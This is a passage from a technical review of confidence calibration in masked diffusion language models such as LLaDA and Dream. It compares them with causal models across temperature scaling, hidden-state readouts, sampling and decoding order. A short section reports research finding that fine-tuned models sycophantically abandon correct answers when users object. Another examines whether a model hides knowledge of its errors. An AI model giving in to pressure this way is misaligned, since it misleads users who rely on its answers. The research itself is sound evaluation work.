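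| LLaDA, MATH-500 | 73.7% | 42.5% | 0.848 |
| LLaDA, GSM-Hard | 67.6% | 33.2% | 0.684 |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 56.0% | 38.9% | 0.534 |

They also propose difficulty-aware temperature scaling (DATS), which sorts the fitting examples by confidence, divides them into five equal groups, and fits a separate temperature for each. A new answer gets the temperature of the group its confidence falls into. Despite its name, this version uses no information about difficulty. A variant that groups problems by their number of operations did about as well (an ECE of 9.3% against 9.4% on the full GSM8K set), but it needs reference solutions, which aren't available for new problems.

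On the held-out GSM8K problems, DATS lowered LLaDA's ECE to 10.1% and Qwen's to 1.6%. LLaDA's five temperatures fall from 10 in the least confident group to about 2.4 in the most confident. The boundaries between the groups are at 95.7%, 97.1%, 97.9% and 98.5% confidence, so four fifths of the answers lie above 95.7%. The overall mean is 94.1%, so the lowest fifth must average roughly 79%. A small group of clearly less confident answers therefore accounts for much of the spread.

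Unlike a single temperature, DATS can change how answers rank near the boundary between two groups. Qwen's second and third groups, which meet at 90.85% confidence, have temperatures of 1.65 and 2.07. An answer with 90.8% confidence drops to about 80%, while one with 90.9% drops to about 75%, so their order reverses. Over five random splits of GSM8K, Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.016 on average. LLaDA's did not change with five groups but fell by 0.008 with ten.

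Large errors remain on the harder tests because the temperature, no matter how high it is, can only bring the odds down towards 1 to 1, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. A model that is right on 15.6% of MATH-500 problems and more than 50% confident in every answer will therefore still have an ECE of at least 34%.

On TriviaQA, the same limit would be only about 7%, because LLaDA answered 43.4% of the questions correctly, yet its ECE stayed at 39%. The temperature search was probably capped at 10. One of the GSM8K temperatures is exactly 10, and when Li and colleagues fitted and tested on the full sets of MATH-500, GSM-Hard and TriviaQA, using five temperatures gave the same ECE as using one. LLaDA's mean confidence on TriviaQA was still about 82% after rescaling. If the temperature was 10, many of the original confidence values must have been almost 100%.

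Other methods avoid the 50% limit. Histogram binning groups answers by confidence and replaces each confidence with its group's accuracy. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. On GSM8K, both methods reduced the ECE of LLaDA and Qwen to nearly zero, though it was apparently measured on the same problems used for fitting. On TriviaQA, even perfect recalibration would do little more than assign every answer a confidence near 43%. This would be more honest than 99%, but it wouldn't make the confidences more useful for ranking answers.

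A temperature also depends on the problems used to fit it. When Li and colleagues fitted one on hard GSM8K problems and applied it to easy ones, Qwen's ECE rose from 5.5% to 12.2%. LLaDA's fell from 25.6% to 18.0%, because LLaDA was so overconfident that almost any correction helped.

### Newer versions of LLaDA

Li and colleagues tested three more masked models on 200 GSM8K problems to see whether the pattern holds beyond one model. The first was LLaDA2.0-mini, which began as a causal model. The second was a version of LLaDA2.0-mini with confidence-aware parallel training (CAP). According to Bie and colleagues, CAP adds a loss that lowers the entropy of predictions that are already correct, so that the model can safely finalize more tokens per step. The third was LLaDA-8B with further fine-tuning.

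| Model | ECE before | ECE after one temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 70.0% | 38.3% | 0.798 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini with CAP | 74.8% | 43.8% | 0.824 |
| LLaDA-8B, further fine-tuned | 48.1% | 28.9% | 0.839 |

These figures may be weaker evidence than they seem that poor calibration and good ranking go together in masked models. If an ECE of 70% reflects overconfidence, the model was right at most 30% of the time, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Bie and colleagues report 94.2% accuracy for LLaDA2.0-mini on GSM8K. Such a large shortfall suggests something went wrong in the test, such as unsuitable decoding settings, answers cut short, or a program that did not recognise the final numbers.

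The AUROC might then measure something other than mathematical correctness. For example, if many solutions broke off before the end, a score of 0.8 could mean that the model was more confident in complete texts than in incomplete ones. Until someone repeats the test with normal accuracy, the result is weak evidence about the calibration or ranking of newer masked models.

### Wrong sums and wrong facts

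Li and colleagues suggest that LLaDA's score reflects how well the parts of an answer fit together more than how likely the answer is to be right. LLaDA rates each token using the whole solution. A wrong intermediate result conflicts with the other numbers and might lower the score, but a false trivia answer can read as smoothly as a true one.

To test this, they built pairs of statements that differ only in the answer and compared the average probability of the answer's tokens. In their arithmetic example, LLaDA gives the result a probability of 98.8% in "23 + 45 = 68" and 70.6% in "23 + 45 = 72". In their factual example, changing Yale's location from New Haven to Boston lowers the probability only from 89.0% to 85.6%. These four figures are also LLaDA's averages in a first run of 100 pairs. The next table shows the larger run, with 500 pairs of each kind.

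| Probe and model | Correct version | Wrong version | Difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, LLaDA | 98.7% | 73.1% | 25.6 points | 0.996 |
| Sums, Qwen | 97.8% | 57.3% | 40.5 points | 1.000 |
| Trivia answers, LLaDA | 88.8% | 86.6% | 2.2 points | 0.571 |
| Trivia answers, Qwen | 31.3% | 13.5% | 17.9 points | 0.734 |

LLaDA reacts about twelve times as strongly to a wrong sum as to a wrong fact, but Qwen reacts more strongly than LLaDA to both. A causal model can therefore detect a wrong sum at least as well as LLaDA without seeing the text that follows. So the probe does not explain why LLaDA ranks its GSM8K solutions better than Qwen does.

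LLaDA stands out in this table for its weak reaction to false facts. The scoring rule may explain this. Qwen has to predict the answer from the question, and it gives even the right answer only 31% because it might have chosen another answer or wording. LLaDA has the answer in its input, and a network that partly copies its input will give a high probability to almost any answer.

Lack of knowledge could also explain the result. LLaDA answered only 43.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and a model that has not learned where Yale is has no basis for giving Boston a low score. Testing only facts that LLaDA states correctly when asked could separate the two explanations. Another test could put the true fact in the prompt. If the score tracks consistency with the visible text, it should then drop for the false answer as sharply as it does for a wrong sum.

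### Is the score a measure of internal consistency?

The idea fits LLaDA's results on GSM8K and TriviaQA, and would also explain why its confidence ranks GSM8K answers well but not perfectly. A student who misreads a word problem and then calculates correctly produces a consistent solution with a wrong answer. LLaDA's AUROC is 0.826 on real solutions and 0.996 on isolated wrong sums, which suggests that many of its errors are harder to detect than a miscalculation.

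Logic puzzles fit less well, though their answers must satisfy strict constraints. Li and colleagues tested LLaDA on three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. In one of them, the model has to work out the order of three objects from a few clues. It was right 86.8% of the time, but its average confidence in right answers was only 0.08 percentage points higher than in wrong ones. On questions about dates, the difference was 0.07 points. (The third task, evaluating true-or-false expressions, gave an accuracy of exactly 0%. Guessing would give about half, so the program probably failed to recognise the answers.)

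Li and colleagues respond that wrong answers on these tasks can still read fluently. That may be true, but it makes it hard to predict which tasks the consistency explanation covers. Answer format may also explain the difference between tests. GSM8K solutions contain many steps that can contradict one another, while a trivia answer is only a few words. One could check this by having LLaDA explain its trivia answers at length, or give only the final number in mathematics.

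Decoding may also contribute, because tokens that LLaDA fixes in the same step may not fit together, and a pass over the finished text could easily detect these mismatches. If the same 128 steps applied to every test, LLaDA fixed about four tokens per step on GSM8K and MATH-500, about two on SVAMP, and no more than one on TriviaQA. Its ranking gets worse in the same order, although GSM-Hard, with four tokens per step and an AUROC of 0.690, does not fit this pattern well. Part of LLaDA's advantage on mathematics could therefore come from detecting flaws that a causal model never produces. Repeating GSM8K with one token per step would show how large that part is.

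The explanation also fits poorly with results from other ways of scoring the same model. When Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities that LLaDA gave to its visible tokens in the last decoding step, the AUROC on GSM8K was 0.547 instead of 0.826, and the mean confidence was close to 100%. The text at that point is almost the same as the finished answer, so if the score reflected how well a solution holds together, filling in the last few blanks should not change the results so much. Li and colleagues note that confidence is close to its maximum during decoding, but do not explain why one further pass changes it so much.

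Two other studies recorded each token's probability at the step when LLaDA fixed the token, with its position still masked. This measure is closer to a causal model's score and to what masked training optimises. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared four models this way on 400 GSM8K problems, using next-token probabilities for the causal models.

| Model | Type | AUROC |
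|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | causal | 0.741 |
| LLaDA-8B | masked | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | causal | 0.624 |
| Dream-7B | masked | 0.565 |

With this score, LLaDA ranks its answers less well than Llama does and only slightly better than Qwen does. Dream, which Li and colleagues did not test, does worse than Qwen, the model it started from. Yadav and colleagues also used a smaller generation budget and a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. The type of average probably matters little, because LLaDA's AUROC changed by only about 0.015 when Li and colleagues switched between the two on a sample of answers from their own study.

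Recalibration worked much better in this setting, where Yadav and colleagues used DATS to reduce LLaDA's ECE from 41.0% to 1.5%. LLaDA is therefore badly overconfident under both scoring rules, but recalibration can correct this under both when accuracy is above 50%. LLaDA is also poorly calibrated at blanks outside question answering. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports typical ECEs of 40% to 70% for labels assigned to texts using LLaDA's raw scores.

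The trivia result, however, seems to depend heavily on the scoring rule. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA-8B, with a ranking measure on which 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Probabilities from the final denoising step scored 0.05 on TriviaQA and 0.09 on GSM8K, while probabilities taken when each token was fixed scored 0.43 and 0.30. For Dream, the second method scored 0.68 on TriviaQA and 0.39 on GSM8K. With that method, both masked models ranked their trivia answers better than their mathematics answers, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for LLaDA.

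Before LLaDA fills in a trivia answer, its probabilities contain some information about whether the answer is right. Most of that information is gone once the answer is part of the input. LLaDA's near-random ranking on TriviaQA is therefore better evidence about rating a finished text than about masked models in general.

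## Correctness signals that a model's confidence leaves out

If a confidence score fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, the model may have no information about which of its answers are right, or it may have that information in a form the score doesn't capture. Yadav and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by adding typing errors to questions for LLaDA, Dream, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then compared LLaDA's confidence with what a simple classifier could learn from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

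### Confidence at the moment of unmasking

Their score uses the probability of each token at the step when the model fixes it. If LLaDA fixes token $x_i$ at step $s_i$, when the partly filled answer is $\tilde{x}^{(s_i)}$, the confidence in an answer of $m$ tokens to question $q$ is the geometric mean

$$c=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\kappa_i\right)^{1/m},\qquad \kappa_i=p(x_i\mid q,\tilde{x}^{(s_i)}).$$

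On clean GSM8K questions, LLaDA's token confidence at unmasking gives an AUROC of 0.666, while Li and colleagues got 0.826 from one more pass over the finished answer. The most likely reason for the gap is that the network has less of the answer in its input when it scores a token at unmasking.

Suppose the model has to add 256 and 347, which make 603, and fills in the hundreds digit first. The 2 and the 3 suggest a 5, and the model may choose it with high probability because it hasn't yet worked out the carry. The score keeps that probability after the model fills in the 0 and the 3. A pass over the finished "503" can give the 5 a lower probability because the whole sum is now visible. *The Confidence Shortcut* describes this kind of failure in multi-digit addition, where decoding by confidence fixes digits that look easy locally before resolving the distant digits they depend on.

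The confidence rule also raises the score, because at each step it fixes the positions with the highest probabilities. Yadav and colleagues' smaller generation budget may also contribute, and LLaDA was right less often in their study (56.0% against 62.9%). Computing both scores for the same answers would show how much depends on timing alone.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tried a score closer to masked training. They hid random parts of a finished answer and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the hidden tokens. For LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, this score reached 0.23 on their ranking measure (0 is random, 1 is perfect), below the 0.30 for confidence at unmasking. When they divided the score by answer length, the result fell to −0.02, so the original score had probably ranked solutions mostly by length.

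### Typing errors in the questions

The main experiment used 400 GSM8K questions, each in a clean version and a version where a program had swapped some characters.

| LLaDA on GSM8K | Clean questions | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 37.3% |
| Mean confidence | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| ECE | 42.8% | 61.0% |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

Accuracy fell by almost 19 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 0.6. On the corrupted questions, LLaDA's confidence averaged only 0.22 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

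Some of the wrong answers may be right answers to a different question, because the program also swapped digits. Only 46% of the corrupted questions kept all their numbers. If 24 apples become 42, a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong, even though its high confidence is reasonable. Altered numbers do not explain the poor ranking, since the AUROC was no better (0.550) on the questions that kept their numbers. They may explain part of the fall in accuracy, although LLaDA was right only 33% of the time on questions that another language model judged to have kept their meaning. However, that model's judgments agreed with the check on numbers barely more often than chance would predict.

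Yadav and colleagues also tried real misspellings from a Wikipedia list, leaving all the numbers intact. With these misspellings, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.633 and its accuracy was 76.5%, 20 points higher than on clean text. Misspellings are very unlikely to raise accuracy that much, so something else must have differed between the two runs, and the AUROC of 0.633 can't safely be compared with the 0.666 on clean text.

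The next table compares all four models in the main experiment. The last two columns give the share of each model's wrong answers that had confidence above 95%.

| Model | Type | AUROC, clean | AUROC, typing errors | Wrong but above 95%, clean | Wrong but above 95%, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | masked | 0.666 | 0.575 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Dream-7B | masked | 0.565 | 0.540 | 77.8% | 18.0% |
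| Llama 3 8B | causal | 0.741 | 0.628 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | causal | 0.624 | 0.612 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

When questions contain typing errors, confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better in both causal models than in either masked diffusion model. The causal models' average lead in AUROC is 0.068 on clean questions and 0.063 on corrupted ones, so the errors did not create the gap. AUROC fell most for Llama (by 0.113), followed by LLaDA (0.091), and changed little for Dream and Qwen. These figures do not support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that typing errors damage the confidence of diffusion models more. Of the four pairings between a causal and a masked model, only Llama and Dream show a statistically clear difference on the corrupted questions.

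Yadav and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into the last two columns, although they look more dramatic. Temperature scaling cuts LLaDA's share from 99.2% to 0.4% without changing the order of any answers. Dream's share also fell sharply when the questions contained errors, so a masked model's confidence does not always stay near its maximum.

Yadav and colleagues tested how LLaDA and Llama interpreted corrupted questions. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly with at least 90% confidence, then had the models rewrite them as clean problems and solve them again. LLaDA recovered 74% of the original numbers and Llama 69%. Each then got about 23% of the problems right and repeated its earlier mistake on about 27%. The two models therefore seem to understand corrupted questions about equally well.

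Yadav and colleagues suggest that LLaDA silently corrects the question and then bases its confidence on how consistent its solution is. That explanation fits a confidence score computed in a pass over the finished answer better than it fits their score, which the model produces while parts of the solution are still blank.

### A detector that cannot rank answers

A linear classifier trained on LLaDA's hidden states separated questions with typing errors from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.996. But when Yadav and colleagues used such a classifier to rank LLaDA's answers to the corrupted questions by how likely they were to be correct, its AUROC was only about 0.53 to 0.55.

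The detector fails here because every question in the test is corrupted. If it gives each of them a score of about 0.99, right and wrong answers tie. It would help only slightly in an equal mixture of clean and corrupted questions. With LLaDA's accuracy on the two kinds, 60.0% of the right answers would belong to clean questions and 58.8% of the wrong ones to corrupted questions. A perfect detector would then rank the answers with an AUROC of

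$$0.600\times0.588+\tfrac12\bigl(0.600\times0.412+0.400\times0.588\bigr)\approx0.594.$$

The first product counts pairs where the right answer belongs to a clean question and the wrong answer belongs to a corrupted one. The bracket counts pairs that tie because the questions are both clean or both corrupted.

The detector is weak because it looks for typing errors, which are a poor guide to which of these questions LLaDA gets wrong. Yadav and colleagues argue more generally that the detector's score depends only on the question, so it cannot reorder the answers. That applies to several answers to one question, but AUROC here compares answers to different questions, and a score for the question can reorder those, for example by rating hard problems lower. In one of their own tests, a classifier trained to predict whether LLaDA would be right from only the hidden states of the question reached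 an AUROC of 0.647, which is better than LLaDA's confidence.

They also trained LLaDA to make the same predictions for corrupted questions as for clean ones. They describe this only as a way to improve accuracy, which rose from 37.2% to 40.5%, but AUROC also rose, from 0.575 to 0.637. A version with an added penalty for confident mistakes on corrupted questions reached an AUROC of 0.632. Its gain over the original model could be due to chance, since the 95% interval (−0.015 to 0.134) includes zero.

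### Reading correctness from the answer

The classifier that worked best looks at the answer. Yadav and colleagues average the hidden states $h_i$ of the answer's $m$ tokens in one of the middle or late layers, and turn the result into an estimate $r$ that the answer is right:

$$r=\sigma(u^{\top}\bar{h}+b),\qquad \bar{h}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_i.$$

Each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, $u$ holds one weight per number, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. $u$ and $b$ were fitted on 200 corrupted questions for which LLaDA's answers were already marked right or wrong, and LLaDA itself was left unchanged. On 400 other questions, this readout raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.665. Among the half of the answers that it rated highest, 49.5% were wrong, compared with 57.5% of the half with the highest confidence.

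Adding clean questions to the fitting data raised the AUROC to 0.720. Yadav and colleagues used this larger set to find out where the information comes from.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the question, without the answer | 0.647 |
| Hidden states of the question, from a pass that includes the answer | 0.676 |
| Hidden states of the answer | 0.720 |

About half the improvement over LLaDA's own confidence (0.575) can be gained from the question alone, and probably reflects the question's difficulty. The other half requires the answer. Simpler signals, such as the answer's length, its least probable token or its average entropy, all scored below 0.59.

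The readout takes its hidden states from a pass over the question and the finished answer, while the unmasking confidence score comes from earlier steps, when parts of the answer were blank. An important missing comparison is with Li and colleagues' score, which also comes from a pass over the finished answer but needs only output probabilities. If that score also ranked the answers to corrupted questions well, the information would reach LLaDA's output, but too late for the unmasking score to record it.

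The readout's benefit varies with the random choice of which characters to swap. Over four draws, the readout raised AUROC on GSM8K by an average of 0.073 (95% interval −0.048 to 0.195), but in one draw AUROC fell by 0.037. In that draw, the automatic selection of settings had picked an unusual combination, a mistake that nobody could notice without labelled answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, AUROC rose in all four draws, by an average of 0.078.

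The benefit also depends on the task. The readout helped on five of eleven benchmarks, did not help on five others, and lowered the AUROC by 0.070 on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. A readout fitted on GSM8K still worked well with wrong keys and extra characters, which were not in its fitting data. On ARC-Challenge, however, the GSM8K readout raised the AUROC by only 0.021, compared with 0.105 after refitting on that test. This weak transfer from mathematics to science suggests that LLaDA does not have a single internal marker for "this answer is right".

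### Asking the model again

Sampling works better if there is enough compute. The model answers the same question $k$ more times, and the share of these answers that agree with the first serves as its confidence. Yadav and colleagues also combined sampling with the readout by averaging the two rankings.

| Extra answers | AUROC, sampling alone | AUROC, sampling and readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.754 |
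| 2 | 0.771 | 0.779 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.801 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.809 |

Generating even one extra answer gives a better ranking than the readout, which scores 0.665, but it doubles the compute needed for generation. With three or more extra answers, adding the readout makes the ranking worse.

Yadav and colleagues argue that the readout is still the better evidence of a gap, because it uses what the model already held, while sampling creates new information. This distinction is doubtful. The extra answers come from the same weights, and their agreement estimates a quantity that the model's output probabilities already imply, namely the total probability of all solutions $y$ that end in the answer $a$:

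$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{y\text{ ending in }a}p(y\mid q).$$

Average token confidence does not measure this quantity. If a model fixes 100 tokens one at a time with a geometric mean probability of 0.98, the whole solution has a probability of only $0.98^{100}\approx0.13$. The remaining 87% could belong to other wordings of the same answer or to different answers, and the token average is the same either way. LLaDA's outputs therefore contain much more information about correctness than an AUROC of 0.575 suggests. Much of the gap that Yadav and colleagues describe between hidden states and output may come from summarising the output with a token average.

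### Available information and honesty

LLaDA's hidden states partly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, yet it gives both about 98% confidence. The score therefore leaves out information that the network contains. Calling the score dishonest would also require that LLaDA believes its wrong answers are wrong, which is less clear, because a classifier can find a pattern that predicts errors even if the model doesn't use it.

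Yadav and colleagues tested this by shifting the hidden states of LLaDA's answers in the direction that the readout associates with correctness. A shift of one unit, which multiplies the readout's estimated odds of correctness by about 2.7, lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.0016, or its probability by about 0.2%. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers. Shifts during decoding did not measurably change accuracy. They conclude that the direction has a causal role in the model's confidence, but that the effect is too small to show that LLaDA relies on it when it answers. The experiments therefore support calling LLaDA's confidence incomplete, but not the claim that it knows which answers are wrong and hides this.

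The same gap exists in causal models, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. When questions contained typing errors, a readout of Llama's hidden states raised its AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721. On clean questions, the gain was only 0.016 and could be chance. Earlier work on causal models, such as *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), also found that hidden states can predict correctness better than output probabilities do.

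Vazhentsev and colleagues trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on labelled answers from tests of ordinary questions, then applied it to masked models on the same tests. The table uses their ranking measure.

| Score | LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | LLaDA-1.5, TriviaQA | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at unmasking | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

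The classifier clearly outperforms the model's own confidence only for LLaDA-1.5 on trivia, and for Dream it ranks the answers less accurately. In these two tests, the gap appears in causal Llama but not in masked Dream, so generation order is unlikely to be the cause. The hidden states could still contain the information where the classifier fails, and a different layer or more labelled answers might reveal it.

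### Confidence in words and pressure from users

Most users never see token probabilities and have to judge a model's certainty by its wording. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between token probabilities and stated confidence in GPT models. One model showed a clear relationship on one dataset and almost none on another. LLaDA's 98% token confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it would say it was sure if asked.

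No one has yet tested the confidence that masked models state in words, or whether these models give up a correct answer when a user disputes it.

Giving in to a user's mistaken view is a form of sycophancy, and it seems to depend heavily on the stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families, from base models to final releases. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version trained further did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Better calibration might therefore do little to protect a model from this pressure.

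Simply comparing the chat versions of LLaDA and Llama would not separate this effect from any effect of generation order because, as Nie and colleagues note, only Llama, the causal model, was also trained with reinforcement learning. A fairer test would compare masked and causal models after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, and record how confident each was before the user objected.

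## Changing the decoding order of a trained model

Running one masked model with different unmasking rules isolates the effect of decoding, because the weights stay the same. Most such experiments use mathematics, code or puzzles, and few measure calibration.

### Two words fixed at once

Fixing several tokens in one step can combine words that don't belong together, as in the earlier "blue wine" example. Suppose a question asks for a European city and its country, and a model gives equal odds to "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy". If the model draws both words at once, it produces a false pair such as "Paris, Italy" half the time. This never happens if it draws the words one after the other.

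Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, express the damage as a difference between entropies:

$$C=H(\text{city})+H(\text{country})-H(\text{city},\text{country})=1+1-1=1\ \text{bit}.$$

Even with perfect probabilities for each blank, a model that fixes both words together misses the true distribution by at least this amount.

Always taking the most probable token does not remove the problem. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to "Paris, France", 0.35 to "Rome, Italy" and 0.25 to "Milan, Italy". "Paris" is then the most probable city, but "Italy" is the most probable country, at 0.60.

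| Order | Answer | Token probabilities when fixed | Geometric mean | True probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Paris, Italy | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Left to right | Paris, France | 0.40 and 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Most confident first | Rome, Italy | 0.58 and 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Both one-at-a-time orders give a true pair, but they give different pairs with different confidence, although the model's probabilities are perfectly consistent.

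A common safeguard is to fix several tokens together only if each has a probability of, say, 0.9 or more. If the probabilities $p_i$ are accurate, the chance that all the chosen tokens are right together is at least

$$1-\sum_i(1-p_i).$$

The lower bound is 0.8 for two tokens at 0.9 confidence but zero for ten, so the rule guarantees nothing for large groups. Overconfidence weakens the guarantee further, so calibration affects the text a masked model generates as well as its apparent confidence.

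Zhong and colleagues ran eight masked models on 58 benchmarks. Those that came closest to matching causal models of similar size mostly wrote in small blocks, and one of them fixed a single token per step. When the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 fixed several tokens at once, they were mostly line breaks, punctuation and stock phrases, which depend little on one another. The model also fixed more tokens per step in correct answers than in wrong ones, probably because more tokens look certain on easier questions, not because working in parallel improves accuracy.

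### Left to right against free order

Decoding one token per step rules out false pairs of this kind and leaves only the effect of order. Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026) did this with LLaDA and Dream in *Where-to-Unmask*. They fine-tuned each model on each test, then kept the weights fixed and always wrote the most probable token. The tests were GSM8K, MATH (a set of harder mathematics problems), 9×9 Sudoku and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

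| Model and test | Left to right | Most confident first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 50.5% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| LLaDA, MATH | 21.5% | 21.5% | 13.5% |
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| LLaDA, StrategyQA | 63.5% | 63.5% | 41.5% |
| Dream, GSM8K | 18.5% | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| Dream, MATH | 33.5% | 23.0% | 8.5% |
| Dream, Sudoku | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Dream, StrategyQA | 60.9% | 78.5% | 64.0% |

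Confidence-first decoding matched or beat left-to-right decoding in seven of the eight comparisons. Random order, which masked training assumes, was usually the worst. Some of Dream's scores are hard to trust. It scored 1.5% on StrategyQA when decoding right to left, while guessing would score about 50%, so many of its answers were probably malformed.

Asano and colleagues also tested an order that uses the reference solution. At each step, it fills the blank where the model most favours the correct token over the strongest alternative. This raised LLaDA's score to 84.5% on GSM8K and 99.5% on Sudoku. They take these scores to indicate how much a better order could achieve, but the order itself reveals part of the solution. On a yes-or-no question, for example, it tends to leave the answer blank until the model favours the correct one.

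Which decoding order does better may also depend on the number of attempts. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared strict left-to-right decoding with confidence-first decoding in blocks of 32 tokens on mathematics and code. Confidence-first decoding was about as accurate or better on one attempt, but left-to-right decoding solved more problems over many attempts. After 1,024 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a programming test, LLaDA had solved 21.3% of the problems only with left-to-right decoding and 0.6% only with confidence-first decoding.

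Their explanation concerns words such as "Therefore" and "Since", after which a solution can continue in several ways. Under the confidence rule, the model skips these words and first fills in easier ones further along, which leave it little choice when it returns to the gap. The entropy of the connecting words when the model fixed them dropped sharply, while the average over all tokens stayed about the same. This could matter for confidence estimates based on repeated sampling, which ranked LLaDA's answers better than token probabilities did. If the free order makes the samples more alike, wrong answers may also agree more often. Ni, Wang and colleagues measured how many problems the samples solved, but not how well agreement among the samples predicts correctness.

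The free order helps most when the answer has to come before the reasoning. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, hid three or four numbers in a long passage and asked for the result of a formula. The prompt required either the reasoning or the answer to come first. All rows except the last use the same LLaDA chat model with one token per step.

| Unmasking rule | Reasoning first | Answer first |
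|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between the top two tokens | 74.7% | 60.0% |
| Highest confidence | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Lowest entropy | 60.4% | 54.5% |
| Random | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| Left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (causal) | 91.8% | 29.4% |

When the answer was placed before the reasoning, decoding with the confidence rule finished the answer at about step 10 of 256 for simple sums and at about step 203 for the hardest formulas. Left-to-right decoding always finished it by about step 13, before any reasoning was visible. But finishing the answer later did not help with the hardest formulas, where LLaDA solved only one of 109 problems.

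As the formulas got harder, LLaDA's confidence, measured as the average probability of its answer tokens over the decoding steps, fell from about 0.99 to 0.55. In the earlier test that scored finished GSM8K solutions, its confidence stayed near 0.94 at every level of difficulty. But 0.55 is still far too high for problems that the model almost never solves.

### BayesER: order and confidence from varied weights

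None of these comparisons shows whether order changes calibration. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) comes closest. Its method, BayesER, estimates how much each prediction would change if the model's weights were slightly different, and uses this to decide which predictions to fix.

The preparation leaves the original model unchanged. Jiang and Park add small adjustable matrices to one or more of the last layers and set their effect to zero. From training examples, they estimate how sensitive the predictions are to changes in these matrices, a quantity called the Fisher information, $F$. They then draw ten versions of the model from a normal distribution centred on the original weights, with covariance

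$$(F+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Changes that strongly affect the predictions get little variation, and a larger $\lambda$ reduces the variation in every direction. Each denoising step then has five parts:

1. Run the original model and keep the 256 most probable tokens for each blank.
2. Run the ten versions and average their probabilities. The result is the posterior predictive distribution, $\bar p(v)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_s p_s(v)$.
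3. Take the most probable token in each average as the guess, and its averaged probability as the posterior confidence.
4. Count the blanks whose posterior confidence reaches a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90. This number, or 1 if it is zero, is how many blanks to fix.
5. Fix that many blanks, starting with the lowest entropy of $\bar p$.

Suppose there are only two versions of the model and two blanks, each with two possible tokens, and the threshold is 0.90. The original model gives its guesses probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92, so the usual threshold rule fixes both. The two versions give 0.98 and 0.56 at the first blank, and 0.93 and 0.91 at the second. The averages are 0.77 and 0.92, so BayesER fixes only the second blank. The model predicts the first again in the next step, with one more token visible.

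Jiang and Park tested the chat version of Dream on programming (MBPP and HumanEval), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), 4×4 Sudoku, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Confidence is again the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens when they were unmasked. The table shows the BayesER settings with the best calibration. "Entropy order" changes only which blanks come first, and keeps the original model's tokens and the usual rule for how many to fix.

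| Test | Threshold rule, accuracy | Threshold rule, ECE | Entropy order, accuracy | Entropy order, ECE | BayesER, accuracy | BayesER, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 57.6% | 29.2% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 56.7% | 16.3% |
| HumanEval | 54.9% | 30.9% | 57.3% | 27.3% | 55.1% | 20.2% |
| GSM8K | 76.2% | 10.0% | 78.2% | 7.1% | 76.9% | 6.5% |
| MATH-500 | 42.4% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 46.3% | 43.5% | 42.7% |
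| Sudoku | 97.6% | 3.1% | 97.6% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 3.0% |
| Countdown | 18.9% | 66.5% | 23.9% | 60.1% | 27.8% | 25.7% |

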